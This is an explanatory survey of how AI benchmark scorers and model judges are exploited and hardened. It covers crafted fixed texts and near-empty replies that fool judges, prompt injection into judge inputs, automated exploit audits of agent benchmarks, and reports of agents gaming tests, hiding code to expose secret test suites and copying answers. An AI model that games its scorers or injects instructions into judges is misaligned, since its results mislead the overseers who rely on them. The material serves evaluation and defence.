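A model judge can give credit to a reply that has nothing to do with the question. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* with a "null model" that returned the same text for every instruction. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 instructions with replies from a reference model.

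Fixed replies that contained self-praise or a request to be chosen won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then crafted a text that imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge confused the fake material with the real comparison. This text had a win rate of 76.8%. Adding a prefix, found by automatically trying many small changes, raised it to 86.5%. The best verified real model at the time had a win rate of 57.5%.

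These are length-controlled win rates, which adjust for the judge's tendency to prefer longer replies. The adjustment raised the null model's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because its reply was short. The method also worked on two other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Crafted fixed text | Best verified real model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
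| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues tuned the prefix on a public set of instructions, without using the benchmarks' own, and it still worked on the benchmarks. However, they knew the layout of each judge's prompt and could query the judge while searching. The result shows that the judge could be manipulated. It doesn't mean that honest models earned their scores this way, since they would be very unlikely to produce such text by accident.

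### Near-empty answers accepted as correct

Other judges accepted replies that nobody had optimised. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when a training run collapsed. The model had learned to write only short openings such as "Solution", and its judge kept marking them correct.

The researchers then gave ten near-empty replies to a range of judges. The replies included a blank space, a colon, "Thought process:" and the word "Solution" in four languages. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and the reply, and decided whether the reply was correct. The next table gives false-accept rates across five sets of maths and general reasoning questions. The worst case is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

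| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Comparing these judges with people on ordinary outputs would not have revealed the fault. Qwen2.5-72B had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 with human graders on 500 real answers, yet it accepted two-thirds of the near-empty answers. Real answers rarely consist of a single colon, so a labelled sample may contain none, but they do occur in evaluations, for example when a model stops early or reaches its output limit.

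To fix the fault, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers, added them to 160,000 ordinary graded examples, and trained Qwen2.5-7B as a judge on the combined set. Comparing it with an existing judge, trained from the same model on the ordinary examples alone, shows how much each part of the training data contributed.

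| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Before training as a judge | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Trained on the ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Trained with the 20,000 openings added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary training produced most of the average improvement, while the added openings mainly reduced the worst cases. The final judge's kappa with human graders was 0.90, the same as GPT-4o's, so it had not simply become too strict.

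Evaluators who can't retrain a judge can change how they use it, with mixed results. Asking for step-by-step reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average false-accept rate from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Hiding the question and showing the judge only the reply and reference answer worked much better for maths, cutting Qwen2.5-72B's false-accept rate from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K's school maths problems. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to understand the answer, it lowered the rate on one set only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

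These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current judges. The test is still useful. A simple rule can reject blank or punctuation-only replies before they reach a judge. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, found that its judge sometimes gave points for empty outputs or missing files. The benchmark uses fixed rules to flag such cases, then has a judge from another model family check whether the evidence supports the score, and sets the score to zero if it doesn't.

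### A script that matched the best models

A null baseline can also be a program that does the task without a language model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) examined their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service, retry failed requests, remove duplicates and submit a clean table. Claude and Kimi models each averaged 97.5 points out of 100, while a script with fixed rules scored 96.8.

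The scaffold retried requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result for every model, which left the models little to decide. The scorer was also flawed, because it checked the format of the submission and the agent's own report but didn't compare the records with the correct ones. An empty data file with a tidy report scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

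Zhang and colleagues had the models do these steps themselves and scored the records against the correct table. Eight models that had looked alike now scored from 0.974 (Claude Fable 5) to zero (two older open models). Both changes were needed to separate the models. With the old scaffold, even an accurate scorer gave every model the same result, because the scaffold submitted the same data for all of them.

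### Correcting a score for chance

If a null baseline scores above zero, the evaluator can rescale the model's score so that the baseline becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1:

corrected score = (s − b) / (1 − b)

Here s is the model's score and b is the baseline. A score of 40% on four-option questions becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. The formula assumes that the model knows the answer to a share x of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is x + (1 − x)b, and setting this equal to s and solving for x gives the correction. This is the earlier correction for scorer errors, with a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 1 − b.

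Correcting for guessing also widens the confidence interval. With 100 questions, a score of 40% has a 95% interval of about 10 points either side. Subtracting the 25% chance rate and dividing by 0.75 gives a corrected score of 20%, with an interval of about 13 points either side.

The assumption of random guessing often fails. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question, and then guesses, scores 50%. The corrected score is 33%, although the model doesn't know the answer to any question. A model that tends to pick plausible wrong answers can score below 25%, which makes its corrected score negative. The corrected score is best read as the distance above chance. It measures the share of questions the model knows only if the model guesses at random on the rest.

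The correction is invalid when a baseline always passes the same items and a real model may fail them. In the τ-bench airline tasks, for example, the do-nothing agent always passes the same 19 of the 50 tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes among the 19 do-nothing tasks | 19 | 6 |
| Passes among the other 31 tasks | 6 | 19 |
| Raw score | 50% | 50% |
| Score corrected for chance | 19% | 19% |
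| Score after removing the 19 tasks | 19% | 61% |

The correction treats both agents as if they had passed all 19 tasks, but only Agent A did. Removing those tasks shows that Agent B is much better at completing requests. Removing them is therefore better than applying the correction when the claim is about completed work and the evaluator can identify the affected tasks.

Removing tasks loses useful information when doing nothing is sometimes right. Without the 19 tasks, the score no longer reflects Agent B's failure to refuse many forbidden requests. If the evaluator can repair the scorer, it is better to keep both groups of tasks and report their scores separately.

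Researchers at ETH SRI Lab built a coding test in which the reported bug has already been fixed, so the agent should leave the relevant code alone. A do-nothing agent would pass every task. Correcting scores for this baseline would mean dividing by zero, and removing the tasks it passes would leave no test. One solution is to pair each task with a version where the bug is still present and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that a do-nothing agent scores zero.

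*DrugTargetWorld* similarly includes a simulated dataset with no drug targets to find, so an agent earns 15 points for naming none. Six of the eight runs that earned those points had not submitted an answer. Requiring an explicit "no target found" would distinguish a correct conclusion from an unfinished run.

### When the null score is close to zero

A scorer that rejects everything gives every null baseline a score of zero, so the evaluator also needs to run known correct answers through the same harness. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing biological images, runs both null baselines and correct answers. An empty folder scored zero, as did a report that described a complete analysis but came with no results. The correct answers scored about 1.0 on every task that had an answer file.

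A harness that passes both checks may still accept plausible wrong answers, because blank replies and fixed texts don't resemble them. Measuring those errors requires a labelled sample. A low null score also doesn't rule out deliberate manipulation. AlpacaEval's judge rejected more than 99% of Zheng and colleagues' ordinary fixed replies but preferred their crafted one in most comparisons.

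## Attacking the scorer before trusting it

In an adversarial check, a person or a language model tries to get a high score without doing the task. The evaluator runs this check before relying on any results, while loopholes are still easy to fix.

### From a map of the system to a repair

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files. When it finishes, the harness runs the tests in the same container and reads the results from a file there. The evaluator starts the check by listing everything the agent can read or change, then lists the places where the scorer relies on any of it.

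| What the scorer relies on | What could go wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Test files | The agent changes them | Run fresh copies in a separate container |
| Software that runs the tests | The agent replaces it | Install it in the separate container |
| Results file | The agent writes its own | Produce the results where the agent has no access |
| A hidden reference solution | The agent finds and copies it | Store it outside the agent's container |

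The attacker then tries to turn one of these weaknesses into a passing score. The attempt is informative only if the evaluated model could do the same. The attacker should therefore start the harness the official way, use the agent's normal tools and not change the benchmark's code before the run, since someone who edits the harness can produce any score.

If the attack works, the evaluator repairs the scorer and checks that legitimate solutions still pass. The attacker should then repeat the old attack and also look for new ones. For example, protecting the test files doesn't stop an agent from writing the results file.

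### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues based their Agentic Benchmark Checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. Its three parts cover task validity, outcome validity and reporting. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. τ-bench's refund tasks lack it, since the do-nothing agent passes them. Outcome validity means that the scorer gives a positive verdict if and only if the agent succeeded, which is not the case when a wrong repair passes SWE-bench's tests.

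The researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. One of the worst faults was in SWE-Lancer, which tests whether agents can implement software features. Its tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the archive's contents without the password and so score 100% without completing any task.

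KernelBench asks models to write fast programs for graphics processors. Its scorer compared each program's output with the correct output on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers in those inputs, not their shape or memory layout. Programs that would fail on other inputs could therefore pass. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined a published set of programs, they found that the scorer had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. This kind of error can occur without any cheating, since a programmer can easily overlook an unusual input.

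The researchers also used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers hidden information from the delay. The scorer looked for the pause command in the database's log without checking that the database had executed it. This fault in outcome validity overstated performance by 32.5 points. Trial runs also showed agents passing another attack suspiciously often. The agents were supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but they could reach the server directly, which was a fault in task validity. Closing this shortcut lowered success rates by 10 points.

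The checklist also finds faults that lower scores. In OSWorld, a test of desktop computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

Someone has to repeat a checklist for every new benchmark and revision. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that automates this by having a coding agent audit a benchmark in three stages. The agent first studies how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and notes each point where data from the evaluated model reaches the scorer. It then searches for eight classes of flaw. Finally, it writes an attack, runs it through the benchmark's official entry point, and refines the attack to pass as many tasks as possible without solving them.

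| Flaw class | What it means | Typical repair |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scorer share an environment | Score in a separate environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep them outside the agent's environment |
| Code execution in the scorer | The scorer runs text from the agent as code | Treat the text strictly as data |
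| Judge prompt injection | Text in an answer acts as an instruction to a model judge | Separate the answer from the instructions |
| Weak string matching | Loose comparison accepts wrong answers | Require near-exact matches for short answers |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Some paths through the scorer give credit without a check | Run empty answers and count errors as failures |
| Trust in untrusted output | The scorer accepts results that the agent could have written | Recompute the results independently |
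| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Remove unnecessary access |

The researchers also turned these classes into 30 yes/no checks for benchmark designers, including whether a null agent scores zero on every task.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and produced a working attack on each. The next table gives the share of tasks each attack passed on the original benchmark and after one round of repairs and a new audit. The percentages come from the task counts in the paper's appendices.

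| Benchmark | Original | After one round of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |
| MLE-Bench | 99% | 99% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |

Nine of the ten original scores were perfect or nearly perfect, although the attacks solved no tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or a whole benchmark, and a few of the benchmark-wide flaws caused most of the inflation in scores. Isolation failures and reliance on output that the agent could have written were each a main cause in four benchmarks.

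Some of the attacks were less realistic than others. On WebArena, the program that stood in for the evaluated model also answered the calls meant for the model judge, which a real model couldn't do in a normal run. But the attack could also read the reference answers, so it would probably have passed most of those tasks with a real judge. On MLE-Bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the attack recovered hidden answers by downloading the original public data, although the audit's rules prohibited downloading files to cheat. Blocking internet access would stop that attack.

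### Why some repairs failed

Another coding agent wrote the repairs, which blocked nearly all the original attacks. But BenchJack then found new ones, and the share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. After three rounds of repairs, that share was zero on OSWorld and WebArena and below 10% on the other two. Wang and colleagues describe this as a reduction from near 100%, which is true for all of them except AgentBench, where the first attack had passed only 33% of tasks.

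On most of the other benchmarks, the agent could interfere with the environment where the scorer ran. In FrontierSWE, for example, the agent has full control of the environment before scoring begins, so it can undermine any check a repair adds. Wang and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks need a new design because changing the scoring code is not enough. Whether a repair lasted depended mainly on whether the scorer's evidence came from a process or container outside the agent's control.

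SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro show how much this matters. Both run the tests in a container that includes the agent's changes, but the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro also blocks network access, keeps test output in a separate location and interprets it outside the container. After one round, 23% of its tasks were still vulnerable, compared with 80% for SWE-bench Verified.

Even the successful repairs have been tested against only one kind of attacker. BenchJack used the same coding agent, Claude Code, for the attacks and the repairs, so a zero means that this agent found no further attack. Wang and colleagues report how often attacks still worked, but not how often honest solutions still passed. Repairs can block honest solutions too. One repair to SWE-bench Verified rejects any solution that changes certain configuration files, which an honest programmer might need to edit.

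### Testing repairs with stronger attackers

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a loop of three agents. A hacker tries to pass without solving the task, a fixer repairs the scorer, and a solver attempts the task honestly. The loop keeps the repair only if the solver passes.

The solver has to be realistic. On KernelBench, the researchers saved money by checking each repair against a single reference solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate programming method that the reference solution didn't use. Nobody would notice this kind of false rejection until a model lost credit for a valid solution.

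The team ran the loop with a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, and then tested the repaired scorers with stronger attackers. On KernelBench, the success rate of attacks fell from 76% to zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 61% to zero for Claude Opus 4.7. The test used only one of the 100 tasks, but all of them share scoring code. On 77 tasks from Terminal-Bench, where each task has its own tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell less, from 39% to 17%. When the researchers told it about publicly known exploits, the repairs lowered its success rate from 50% to 39%.

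The number of tasks that look vulnerable also depends on what the attacker knows. Zhong and colleagues had three leading models attack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the scoring code, and the models got past the scorer on 323 of them (16%). BenchJack, which could read the scoring code, passed every Terminal-Bench task it tried.

In a follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this knowledge directly. They first moved each scorer to a separate environment and gave it only the files the task was supposed to produce. They then ran a repair loop with a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the hacker. The table gives success rates per attempt for a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

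| What Claude Opus 5 was doing | Original scorer | Separate environment | Separate environment and repair loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the task honestly | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attacking with no help | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attacking with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attacking with the scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation alone stopped most attacks based on known exploits, but it barely affected an attacker who could read the scoring code. Even against the full procedure, that attacker succeeded 63.1% of the time. An agent normally can't read the code during an evaluation, so the row for attacks with no help is closest to ordinary conditions. But a public benchmark's code may have been in the model's training data, so the last row is a reasonable warning.

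Repeating the attack after each repair also helped. Zeng and colleagues tried a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. When the repair included checks to protect honest solutions, Opus 5's attacks still succeeded 83.3% of the time if it could read the code. Without those checks, the attack rate was 72.5%, but the success rate of honest solutions fell to 83.0%. The full loop did better on both measures.

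These results apply to tasks that Luna could already solve, because the loop needs a working solver. On harder tasks, it may be impossible to check automatically that a repair still accepts honest work. A few failed attacks are also weak evidence that a task is secure. Zeng and colleagues found that, after repair, 201 of 295 vulnerable tasks across three benchmarks withstood all three unaided attacks by Opus 5. But an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail three times in a row about a third of the time.

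### What a successful attack proves

An exploit shows that a model could fake a benchmark score, not that published scores are fake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show models using BenchJack's exploits in normal runs, and that models might find some of them hard to construct. BenchJack could fake a pass on every WebArena task, but this is compatible with the finding by Zhu and colleagues, who estimated that the benchmark overstates agents' performance by only 5.2%.

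A model may never find a loophole in its scorer. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models using only a judge's verdicts as the reward, and built one judge to accept every answer that wasn't in a box. Models prepared to give unboxed answers began to exploit this after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. A model without that preparation gave only 5 unboxed answers in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. This was one planted loophole, and an agent that searches for weaknesses could behave differently.

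An evaluator has to examine real runs to find out how inaccurate scores are. *TestJack* (2026) wrote new tests from the task requirements and applied them to 4,487 runs by leading models that had passed one of five coding benchmarks. In 1,545 of these runs (34.4%), the solution broke a requirement. Counting them as failures lowered the success rate over all runs from 50.6% to 33.2%. The new tests don't distinguish deliberate cheating from honest mistakes, so the 34.4% measures false accepts rather than reward hacking.

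An evaluator doesn't need proof of past cheating to justify a repair, especially if the benchmark will be used on stronger models. If the benchmark's design rules out a full repair, the evaluator can still use it, but has to rely more on reading the transcripts of successful runs.

### Instructions hidden in an answer

A model judge has to read the answer it grades, and the answer can contain text meant to influence the grade, which is called a prompt injection. This text may be a direct command to the judge, a fake grade, or an imitation of the layout of the judge's prompt. An attack of the last kind won most comparisons on AlpacaEval by giving the same crafted reply to every instruction.

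Inspect's built-in model judges take three precautions, according to UK AISI:

- **The last grade counts.** The judge has to end its reply with a grade, and Inspect reads the last one it finds. If the judge quotes a fake grade from the answer while reasoning, the quotation doesn't become the verdict. An evaluator who customises the grade format has to preserve this behaviour.
- **Field markers carry a random code.** Markers show the judge where the answer begins and ends. Each includes an eight-character code that Inspect creates for that grading request, after the model has written its answer, so a forged marker can't contain the right code. The prompt tells the judge to treat markers without the code as part of the answer.
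- **Old markers are rewritten.** Some custom prompts still use fixed markers without a code. If the same markers appear in an answer, Inspect alters them slightly so that they no longer match. UK AISI calls this only a partial defence, because a judge may still read an altered marker as the end of the answer, and Inspect doesn't alter lookalikes made with unusual characters.

The random codes make every prompt different, so Inspect can't reuse a stored reply from the judge, and rescoring a log may give slightly different grades. The default prompts are also about 150 tokens longer than before.

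All three precautions help keep the answer separate from the instructions, but they can't make the judge follow those instructions. If an answer persuades the judge that wrong work is right, the judge's own final grade will be wrong, and Inspect will record it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) makes a similar distinction between attacks that give the judge a command and attacks that change how it perceives the content. Filters that look for commands can miss the second kind because it may not contain any.

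The choice of prompt template alone changed judges' robustness by up to 40 percentage points in a test of 15 attack methods cited by the survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Evaluators should therefore test the exact combination of judge and prompt they plan to use. One way is to add several kinds of injected text to outputs known to be wrong, then compare the false-accept rates with and without it. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be about 3%.

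### Why a panel may not stop an injection

A majority vote protects against an injection only if most of the judges resist it, so adding judges doesn't help if the same text fools them all. The near-empty answers described earlier fooled judges from several developers. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* also reports that short phrases developed on small models reliably raised the scores given by larger judges.

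Maloyan reports the most favourable evidence for panels. Maloyan's attack repeatedly rewrote the injected text to make it more effective, and an attack counted as successful if it moved a score by at least two points or reversed a comparison.

| Judges | Attack success |
|---|---|
| One (Gemma 3 4B) | 73.8% |
| Panel of three | 39.4% |
| Panel of five | 26.8% |
| Panel of seven | 19.3% |

The panels mixed models from different families, and single-family panels gave much less protection in preliminary tests. Voting alone can't explain the gain. If an attack fooled each of three judges 73.8% of the time, it would fool a majority at least 61% of the time, however their failures overlapped. The three-judge panel was fooled less often than that, so some of its members must have been harder to fool than Gemma. Attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus alone, for example, succeeded 45.7% and 42.9% of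 the time. An evaluator might get much of the benefit by replacing Gemma with a more resistant judge.

The panel is still vulnerable because attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Between the open models that Maloyan tested, 50.5% to 62.6% of successful attacks carried over. Those judges are old, but newer models also share weaknesses. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found that injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. The study tested web agents, and judges may respond differently.

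Suppose the 82.5% also held for judges. A text that fools the strongest judge in a panel of three would then have an 82.5% chance of fooling each of the others. It needs only one more vote for a majority, so it would succeed at least 82.5% of the time, or 97% if the other two judges fail independently. Requiring all three judges to accept the answer would lower the 97% to 68%, but the panel would also reject more correct answers.

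A scorer that doesn't read the answer as language, such as a test suite or a check of the final database, can block an injection that fools every judge. It has no instructions for the injected text to override. This protection holds only if the scorer runs where the agent can't change it. For essays and other work that only a reader can grade, the evaluator can have people review a sample of the answers that the panel accepted, including those it accepted unanimously.

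## Screening finished runs for suspicious results

To find out whether a model used a loophole, the evaluator has to examine the finished runs, starting with those the scorer passed. Evaluators typically flag unusual runs, search the transcripts with a language model, confirm the findings by hand, and decide what to do with each unearned success. This changes some results by a fraction of a point and cuts others in half.

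### Flagging, searching and confirming

The easiest flags to compute use only the verdicts and a few basic facts from the log. One is when a model solves hard items but fails easier items of the same kind. Another is when a run is implausibly short, such as three commands for a task that takes an expert eight hours.

Reviewers can use the two flags to decide where to start reading, but neither flag proves anything. Honest results can also be uneven. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them and failed every attempt at another third. A run may also be short because the model is already good at using the software.

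Reading a small random sample is a poor way to find rare behaviour. If 3 of 1,000 transcripts contain cheating, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 14% chance of seeing at least one of them. METR normally has about 1,000 runs per model and flags suspicious ones using language models, keyword searches and reading by its staff. Several people then check the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores.

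The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, built a search tool for the same purpose. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI staff developed the instructions for the reviewer models. They began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as any internet search or any success that differed from the intended solution. After reading the flagged transcripts, they narrowed the criteria and added examples of what to flag and what to ignore. They also stored the human labels so they could test later versions of the tool on the same cases.

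CAISI uses several reviewer models and combines their scores. Disagreements between the reviewers helped its staff find unclear rules. Telling the reviewers whether the run had passed and what the intended solution was also made them more accurate. Without the intended solution, they raised false alarms on security challenges, where the hidden answer can be in many places and a legitimate search for it can look odd.

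### Looked-up answers, gamed scorers and altered tests

A flagged success may be unearned for different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| What happened | Who did it | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked-up answer | The model | The agent finds a published walkthrough online | Set the run to zero and block the source |
| Gamed scorer | The model | The agent disables the checks inside a test | Set the run to zero and repair the scorer |
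| Altered test | The submitter | A developer gives the agent the answers in advance | Remove the whole entry |

CAISI calls the first "solution contamination" and the second "grader gaming". Altering the test casts doubt on every result in the entry, including those that look normal, though it isn't evidence of how the model behaves.

Writers use the general terms differently. CAISI uses "cheating" for what models do. Terminal-Bench's organisers, who run a public leaderboard for command-line agents, call that "reward hacking" and keep "cheating" for submitters who change the benchmark or give their agent task-specific information.

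Some lookups are acceptable. On CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites through known vulnerabilities, CAISI's old prompt barred models from looking up further information about the vulnerability, but CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code, as human researchers do. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, the old prompt did not forbid searching for walkthroughs. A model that did so had broken no stated rule, although its success was still not evidence of skill. CAISI has since rewritten the rules, and the clearer prompts reduced false alarms from its reviewers.

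### What CAISI found in its own logs

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report what the tool found when CAISI ran it over transcripts from past evaluations.

| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs with an unearned success |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Read or installed newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks to pass the tests | 0.2% |
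| Cybench | Searched online for answers and walkthroughs | 0.3% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's internal version) | Crashed the server without using the specified vulnerability | 4.8% |

These figures are shares of all logs, so scoring the runs as zero would lower the average success rate by the same number of points, about 0.3 on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8 on CVE-Bench. All the figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed cases.

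CVE-Bench probably stands out because its shortcut was easy and general. The scorer checked whether the server had gone down, and a generic denial-of-service attack can overwhelm or crash a server without using the vulnerability the task is about. By contrast, an agent that looks up a software repair has to find the right one for each task.

### Why METR's estimates changed so much

METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. To estimate it, METR measures how long human experts need for each task and fits a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. According to OpenAI, the first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and discounting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

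A few runs can have this much effect because the time horizon depends mostly on long tasks, where genuine successes are rare. In the next table, an agent attempts 20 tasks of each length and gains seven unearned successes, all on the longest tasks.

| Task length | Earned successes | All successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 18 | 18 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 15 |
| 4 hours | 12 | 12 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 11 |
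| 16 hours | 3 | 7 |
| Average score | 56% | 63% |
| Length with 50% success | 5.7 hours | 9.5 hours |

The last row is a simple estimate of the time horizon, interpolated between neighbouring task lengths on a logarithmic scale. Seven unearned successes in 100 runs raise the average by 7 points but lengthen the time horizon by about two-thirds. If the agent had gained them on one-hour tasks, where it already passed 18 of 20, the time horizon would barely have changed.

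Agents may also be more likely to cheat on the tasks that matter most for this measure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them.

METR (2026) detected more cheating by a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a secret test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats such runs.

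| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Its current tasks also give unreliable results above 16 hours. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

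The differences between CAISI's and METR's results have several causes. Models differ in how often they cheat, tasks differ in how easy the shortcuts are, and an average is less sensitive than a time horizon to a few successes on hard items. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats.

### Keeping, zeroing, removing or rerunning

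After confirming that a success was unearned, the evaluator has to choose how to count it. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 items and reviewers find that 10 of the passes were unearned. Counting those 10 as passes gives a score of 60%, counting them as failures gives 50%, and removing them gives 50 out of 90, or about 56%.

Evaluators should keep a flagged success if the reviewers decide that the method was legitimate. Keeping it might also be right if the claim is about what an agent can achieve by any means, as in some security tests, but the evaluators should then say so.

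Scoring the run as zero makes sense when the task stated the rule that the model broke. But a zero also treats the model as unable to solve the item honestly, which may be false. A model that finds the answer online in its first minute might have solved the item if the search had failed. In a test of dangerous capability, zeroing such runs could make a model look safer than it is.

Removing the flagged items assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. That usually overestimates the model, since cheating helps it more when it is stuck. Removing them can also discard the most informative items, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, where it left METR with no data for several long tasks.

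If the evaluator has the resources, the best option is to close the loophole and run the items again. The developers of IQuest-Coder, an open coding model, did this after reporting a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. According to a technical review titled *IQuest-Coder-V1*, they had used outdated copies of the test environment. In these copies, the model could read later versions of the software in the project's `.git` folder, which could include the fix that the task asked for. They repeated the evaluation in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%.

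The difference is 26 of the 500 tasks, but the model may not have cheated on exactly 26. It may have copied the answers to some tasks in the first run and then solved them honestly in the second. Chance also affects the difference, since Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores on this benchmark can vary by several points.

The loophole is simple to close. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a set-up that deletes all project history after the date of the bug report and blocks network access. CAISI now also runs coding evaluations offline. For security tasks, it lets models install software and visit a list of approved websites, because consulting documentation is often legitimate.

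### Rules for a public leaderboard

Screening is harder when outsiders run the evaluation and send in the results. After several incidents, Terminal-Bench's organisers announced new rules for version 2.0 of their leaderboard:

- Every passing trial has to come with a transcript.
- An agent acting as a judge examines all the passing trials in a submission.
- A trial with reward hacking, such as finding the solution online, scores zero.
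- Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The organisers also plan to publish the judge, so that developers can check their own runs first.
- If a submitter has altered the benchmark, the organisers take down the whole entry and decide case by case whether the organisation may resubmit.

The incidents show why the penalties differ. One developer, OpenBlock, had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent's program, and later apologised publicly. Another, QuantFlow, had uploaded each task's tests with its agent, and said this was an accident. Zeroing single trials would not be enough in these cases, because the agents had the answers or tests even in trials where the transcript didn't show them being used.

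The judge reads only passing trials, which reduces the work. Transcripts are limited evidence because the submitter produces them. The organisers automatically check for misconfigured submissions but say they rely on the community to find some cases afterwards.

### Searching many transcripts together

A judge that reads one transcript at a time can miss a pattern visible only across several. *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, introduces Meerkat, a tool that searches whole collections of transcripts. It first groups similar transcripts into clusters, and clusters into larger clusters. An agent then receives a description of the behaviour to look for, explores the clusters, compares suspicious transcripts with their neighbours, and scores how likely each one is to be part of a violation.

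The researchers ran Meerkat on 364 transcripts from the entry that led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard in March 2026, which had a pass rate of 81.8%. The entry used the ForgeCode scaffold, and its agent worked with a notes file named `AGENTS.md`. On two tasks, the notes clearly contained the exact answer the scorer expected. For one of these tasks, the notes recorded that an earlier run had failed and included the name it should have written. The agent copied the name, then looked in the same file to confirm it.

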